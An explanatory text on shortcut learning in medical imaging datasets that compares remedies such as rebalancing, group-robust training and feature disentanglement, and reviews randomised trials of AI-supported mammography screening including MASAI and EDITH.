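Datasheets are usually written once, but users keep finding problems for years. In *The Data Artifacts Glossary*, Gameiro, Woite and colleagues (2025) propose a public list of known problems for each medical dataset. Anyone can add to it, and other contributors review each change, as in open-source software. They began with MIMIC-IV, the records of more than 70,000 intensive-care patients in Boston. One entry concerns pulse oximeters, the finger clips that estimate oxygen in the blood, which more often missed dangerously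 low levels in Black and Hispanic patients. A researcher who reads it can use laboratory measurements instead, where they exist. Another entry notes that staff measured some groups' blood sugar more often than others', so the number of measurements in a record partly depends on the patient's group.

The glossary would suit discoveries like that of the CMMD serial numbers, which came long after the dataset's release. But it relies on volunteers, and an entry can appear only after somebody has found the problem, so a dataset may have no entries either because it is free of bias or because nobody has looked.

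## Repairing a dataset or collecting a better one

A researcher who has found a shortcut can repair the dataset or collect a better one. Repair is cheaper, but it usually depends on the exceptions, the records in which the shortcut points to the wrong label. Suppose the two invented hospitals supplied 10,000 training scans in the same proportions as before, with 4,500 diseased and 500 healthy scans from hospital A and the reverse from hospital B. The exceptions are the 500 healthy scans from A and the 500 diseased scans from B, and only they distinguish the scanner's mark from the disease.

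### How the main remedies work

The simplest remedy is to delete the shortcut, for instance by cropping the mark out of every scan, but the scanner may leave other traces, such as a difference in contrast. In the news corpus, the scores barely fell after Verma deleted every mention of Reuters, because the writing style still revealed the publisher.

Some methods remove the shortcut inside the model. A neural network turns each image into a list of numbers before classifying it. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) describes a method that takes images of one class, some with the shortcut and some without, and calculates the direction in which the two groups' numbers differ. It then moves every image to the same position along that direction, so the classifier can no longer use the difference. If the same numbers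 also carry information about the disease, the method removes that too. A variant instead retrains the network with a penalty for reacting to changes in that direction.

Rebalancing breaks the link between hospital and diagnosis. The researcher can keep 500 scans of each kind and discard the other 8,000, or keep everything and count each exception nine times. The second option is propensity weighting in another setting and has the same drawback, because the 10,000 weighted scans carry only about as much information as 3,600 equally weighted ones. Balancing the hospitals also deals with every trace a hospital leaves, including traces nobody has noticed. A less demanding version is to train the network on all the data and then retrain only its last layer on a small balanced set. This assumes that the network has already learned to detect the real sign of the disease but gives it too little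 weight.

Group-robust training changes the training objective. Ordinary training rewards average accuracy, which favours the mark, even though a rule based on the mark is wrong for every exception. A rule based on the visible sign is right for 80% of each group, where a group is one combination of hospital and diagnosis. Group-robust training measures the errors in each of the four groups and gives more weight to whichever group is doing worst, which favours the sign. A large network can still rely on the mark if it memorises the exceptions, because its training errors then vanish in every group. Researchers therefore stop the training early or restrict how closely the network can fit the data.

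Feature separation splits the network's learned features into one set that predicts the disease and another that predicts the shortcut, and penalises any statistical dependence between the two sets. An adversarial version trains a second classifier to predict the shortcut from the network's features, while training the network to make that classifier fail.

The last approach is to look for rules that hold across several sources. Suppose the mark agreed with the diagnosis for 95% of one year's scans and 85% of the next year's, while the visible sign agreed for 80% in both years. Invariant risk minimisation, the best-known method of this kind, favours features whose relation to the label stays the same, so it should select the sign. If the mark had been equally reliable in both years, this criterion would not favour the sign over the mark.

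| Remedy | What the researcher must know |
|---|---|
| Deleting the shortcut from the records | What it is and where it appears |
| Deleting it inside the network | Which images contain it, for a sample from one class |
| Rebalancing | Its value for every record |
| Retraining the last layer | Its value for enough records to make a small balanced set |
| Group-robust training | Its value for every training and validation record |
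| Feature separation | Its value for every training record |
| Rules that hold across sources | Which source each record came from |

### Two comparisons from 2026

Delzer and Bender compared five remedies under deliberately harsh conditions. They used five image collections and made two versions of four of them, which gave nine datasets. Eight had only 1,000 images each, and in at least one class the shortcut matched the label for 98% of the images. Each group of exceptions, where the shortcut and label did not match, therefore had eight images for training and two for choosing the settings.

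One remedy in their comparison generates new exceptions. An algorithm edits an image until the model's prediction changes, and an expert then judges the edited image. If the expert thinks the tissue is still healthy, the model must have responded to something irrelevant, and the image is added to the training set with its original label.

Each score below is the mean accuracy over the four groups, so a model that relies entirely on the shortcut scores 50%. The columns for tissue, smiles and hair use the versions in which the shortcut matched the label in both classes.

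| | Cancer in tissue (shortcut: hospital's colour tint) | Smiling (watermark) | Blond hair (sex) | Ovarian follicle stage (size) | Mean of all nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 55.3 | 51.3 | 72.7 | 72.5 | 64.7 |
| Retraining the last layer | 63.2 | 57.5 | 73.1 | 82.7 | 68.8 |
| Group-robust training | 72.6 | 56.3 | 73.0 | 79.2 | 71.3 |
| Deleting the shortcut inside the network | 72.1 | 65.9 | 74.4 | 76.6 | 75.2 |
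| Penalising reactions to the shortcut | 81.3 | 68.7 | 74.5 | 79.8 | 78.9 |
| Adding edited images | 78.7 | 79.6 | 79.1 | 83.9 | 84.1 |

Adding edited images did best overall, but the comparison favoured it because the "expert" was a second network that Delzer and Bender had trained on balanced data, which a researcher with only the confounded dataset would not have. A human expert would have had to judge about 4,000 edited pictures for each dataset of 1,000. The ranking also varied between datasets. In the other version of the tissue data, where the tint matched the label in only one class, adding edited images did not improve the score of 75.4, while retraining the last layer raised it to 81.8. With two validation images in a group, the accuracy for that group can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, so the researchers had little information for choosing the settings.

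Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, tested feature separation with far more data. They drew their training sets from collections of about 40,000 to 100,000 images and made the shortcut match the label 95% of the time. One task was to detect fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays, with the patient's sex as the shortcut. Another was to detect deposits under the retina in eye scans, with artificial noise as the shortcut. The third was to sort handwritten digits, with thick or thin strokes as the shortcut. The hardest test reversed the link, so the shortcut matched the wrong label 95% of the time. The table gives AUCs.

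| | X-rays, original test | X-rays, link reversed | Eye scans, link reversed | Digits, link reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.79 | 0.46 | 0.74 | 0.88 |
| Rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Adversarial classifier | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Separation by distance correlation | 0.79 | 0.49 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| The same, with rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
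| Separation by mutual information | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.98 |

Distance correlation and mutual information both measure how strongly the two sets of numbers are related. Separation by distance correlation hardly helped on the X-rays until the researchers also rebalanced the data, probably because sex matched the diagnosis for 95% of patients. Features that correctly identify sex and diagnosis are then strongly related, so the penalty discourages the model from learning them. Rebalancing removes this problem. Separation by mutual information worked without rebalancing but took 52 minutes to train on the X-rays, compared with 3 minutes for distance correlation with rebalancing.

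Rebalancing alone did about as well as the best methods on the X-rays, and it is by far the easiest to apply. It probably did well because there were many more than eight exceptions to learn from. But it left more of the shortcut in the model. A simple classifier, which would be right 50% of the time by chance, could guess a patient's sex from the disease features 67% of the time after rebalancing alone, compared with 54% after rebalancing and distance correlation together.

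A weak shortcut may not be worth repairing. For the digits, no method improved much on ordinary training until the shortcut matched the label more than about 85% of the time. Müller and Berens dealt with only one known shortcut at a time, and they warn that a model may switch to another when it can no longer use the first.

### When nobody has labelled the shortcut

A downloaded dataset rarely comes with labels showing which records are exceptions. Delzer and Bender tried to identify them with a method that maps which parts of each image influenced the model and groups similar maps together. For four of the nine datasets, the method gave no usable labels. In the smiling dataset, only 20% of the unsmiling faces it marked as having a bold watermark had one. In one version of the tissue data, it picked out a few images with a black bar across them instead of separating the images by hospital.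 Delzer and Bender also knew which shortcut they were looking for, which someone with a new dataset would not.

Another approach is to look for records that are exceptions to the shortcut. One method trains a model, treats its mistakes as the exceptions and gives them more weight in a second round of training. The first round has to stop early, because a fully trained network will have memorised the exceptions and make no mistakes. Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, instead finishes training, alters every training image in the same way and checks which predictions change. Predictions that rest on memory change far more often than those that rest on the shortcut. Kumar tested this on Waterbirds, a collection in which 95% of waterbirds appear against water and 95% of landbirds against land. Rebalancing with the detected exceptions raised accuracy in the worst group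 from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% when the true backgrounds were known.

Keeping only the difficult records is not a reliable repair. In *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*, Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested ways of shrinking a dataset to save computing time. Some methods weakened the link between shortcut and label by favouring difficult records, but models trained on the smaller sets were not reliably better on records where the shortcut points to the wrong label.

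If hospital A had supplied all the diseased scans and hospital B all the healthy ones, rebalancing would have no exceptions to count more often, and a column naming the hospital would be identical to the diagnosis. No calculation on the same records can make up for this complete lack of overlap. Edited images can still help, as Bender and others found in earlier work, because the expert supplies the information that the dataset lacks. Without such an expert, somebody has to collect healthy scans from hospital A and diseased scans from hospital B.

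### Borrowing from trial design

Nobody can assign a disease by chance, but the people who build a dataset can control much of what happens around it. Their most useful rule is that every site should supply every class in the same proportions. If each of the two hospitals had supplied 2,500 diseased and 2,500 healthy scans, the dataset would look like this:

| Scan | Diseased | Healthy | Best guess |
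|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A's mark, sign present | 2,000 | 500 | Diseased |
| Hospital A's mark, sign absent | 500 | 2,000 | Healthy |
| No mark, sign present | 2,000 | 500 | Diseased |
| No mark, sign absent | 500 | 2,000 | Healthy |

The mark now predicts disease no better than chance. This would still be true if hospital A supplied most of the scans, provided that half of each hospital's scans were of diseased patients.

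Partial balance can still leave a model's probabilities wrong. Suppose hospital A supplied 70% of the diseased scans and 30% of the healthy ones. The best guess would still follow the sign, with or without the mark, and accuracy would be 80%. But a model that reports probabilities would give a 90% chance of disease for a scan with both the sign and the mark, and 63% for a scan with the sign alone. At a third hospital where every scan carries the mark, it would overestimate the chance of disease for every patient with the sign.

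A dataset with equal numbers of diseased and healthy scans also misrepresents most clinics. In the balanced dataset, 80% of patients with the sign are ill. In a clinic where 10% of patients have the disease, 31% of those with the sign are ill, so developers have to adjust the model's probabilities before anybody uses them.

The order of measurement matters because machines drift and staff change. A laboratory that runs all its diseased samples in March and all its healthy ones in April confounds disease with the month of measurement. It should shuffle the samples or, as in a blocked trial, put ten diseased and ten healthy ones in each batch. The same software should then export, crop and compress every file, which would probably have prevented the difference in image size between the two classes of the Saudi mammography collection.

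The people who label the scans should not see the hospital's name or the patient's notes, for the same reasons that trialists blind assessors. The collectors should also record every scan they leave out, with its site, provisional diagnosis and reason for exclusion. A user could then see, for example, that hospital B had discarded a tenth of its healthy scans as blurred while hospital A had discarded none.

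### Randomising a small share of choices

Websites that choose what people see can collect better data because they control the treatment. Facebook's advertising records were hard to adjust for confounding because the company does not keep the information its auctions use. A website can avoid this problem by making a small share of its choices at random and recording the probability of each choice at the time.

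Suppose a news site has two articles, A and B. It prefers to show A to regular readers and B to new ones, but on one visit in ten it tosses a coin instead. Its preferred article then has a 95% chance of appearing and the other a 5% chance. Regular readers click on A 10% of the time and on B 12%. New readers click on A 2% of the time and on B 4%. After 5,000 visits of each kind, the log would on average contain:

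| | Times shown | Clicks | Recorded probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular readers, article A | 4,750 | 475 | 0.95 |
| Regular readers, article B | 250 | 30 | 0.05 |
| New readers, article A | 250 | 5 | 0.05 |
| New readers, article B | 4,750 | 190 | 0.95 |

The raw click rates are 9.6% for A and 4.4% for B, although B does better with both kinds of reader. Dividing each click by the recorded probability of showing that article corrects this. Article A would get 475/0.95 + 5/0.05 = 600 clicks in 10,000 visits, or 6%, and B would get 30/0.05 + 190/0.95 = 800, or 8%. The current system gets 7%, so the log shows that the site would get more clicks by showing everybody B, although it has never tried that.

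This is propensity weighting again, except that the site has the exact probabilities and does not have to estimate them. The calculation did not require data on which readers were regulars.

Weighting makes the estimate noisier because rare choices count heavily. Each click on A by a new reader counts 20 times, so eight such clicks instead of five would have raised the estimate for A from 6% to 6.6%. If the site had tossed its coin on only one visit in a hundred, each of those clicks would have counted 200 times.

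### Trials of finished models

Even a model trained on a well-designed dataset may not help anybody. To find out whether it does, researchers need to estimate the effect of using the software compared with care without it. The best example so far comes from breast screening.

In Sweden's usual screening programme, two radiologists read every mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned women to this standard reading or to reading with AI support. The software sent low-risk scans to one radiologist and high-risk scans to two, and helped the radiologists look for cancers. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, reported the final results in January 2026. The trial randomised 105,934 women and excluded 19 from the analysis. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*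 gives the sizes of the two groups, and *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* gives the figures for detection and workload.

| | AI-supported reading | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
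| Share of healthy women correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

AI support also reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44.2%.

Interval cancers are those that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last screening. The trial mainly tested whether AI support would lead to more of them, since one tired radiologist might miss what two would catch. The researchers decided in advance to count AI support as no worse if the ratio of the interval cancer rate with AI support to the rate without it was credibly below 1.20. The ratio was 0.88, with an interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the trial narrowly met its standard. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* states that the technology reduces later diagnoses by 12%. The interval does not support that claim, because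 it includes an increase of 18%.

The evidence for a rise in detection is much stronger, with a ratio of 1.29 (interval 1.09 to 1.51), but the value of that rise to patients is less certain. Screening with AI support found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but only 0.2 fewer interval cancers followed. Some of the remaining extra cancers may be ones that the next screening round would have caught, in which case earlier treatment could help, and others may be ones that would never have caused harm. Sensitivity does not distinguish between the two, because finding harmless cancers also raises it.

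A test on archived mammograms could not have answered the trial's main question, because it can measure how well software ranks cancers above healthy breasts but not how radiologists will behave once the software has labelled a scan low-risk. Archived labels also depend on the old way of reading, since a cancer that both radiologists missed and nobody diagnosed later counts as a healthy breast. But the trial does not show how the software works. If the software relied partly on some trace that Swedish equipment leaves in the images, the benefit to Swedish women would be real but might not carry over to another country.

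An observational study of the German programme reached a similar result. According to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, among 463,094 women. The agreement is reassuring, but it is a single case. Screening records also cannot rule out that the radiologists used AI on different kinds of scan from those they read without it.

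A trial can also test the effect of acting on a prediction. In ScreenTrustMRI, another Swedish trial, software picked out 1,315 women whose mammograms looked clear but whose risk of cancer seemed high, and the researchers randomly assigned them to MRI or no MRI. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) reports that, over 27 months, 4.8 per 1,000 women offered MRI had an interval cancer, an invasive cancer larger than 15 millimetres or a cancer that had reached the lymph nodes, compared with 26.1 per 1,000 of the others. If the groups were about equal in size, that is roughly 3 women against 17, so the trial shows a clear benefit but gives only an imprecise estimate of its size.

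That trial shows that MRI helps the women this software selects, but not that the software selects women better than doctors could by other means. The researchers point out that MRI prevented 19.4 interval cancers per 1,000 women in their trial and only 4.1 in an earlier one, which had selected women by breast density. But nobody randomised women between the two trials, so that comparison could be confounded.

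A much larger trial, EDITH, will test AI reading in England. Its registry entry, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), lists a planned enrolment of 660,000 women at about 30 centres. The trial randomly assigns each clinic's days to standard reading, AI reading after the first radiologist, or AI sorting of the scans beforehand. It also randomly assigns which company's software each centre gets. Women whose scans the software cannot read, for example because of implants, stay in the group assigned to their clinic day. CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026), published in November, appears to report the start of this trial.

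EDITH may also produce a better dataset than most. Researchers will be able to request the mammograms, and each centre will supply images from women with and without cancer who were scanned in the same clinics. Recognising the centre would therefore help a model predict cancer much less than it would in the two-hospital collection.
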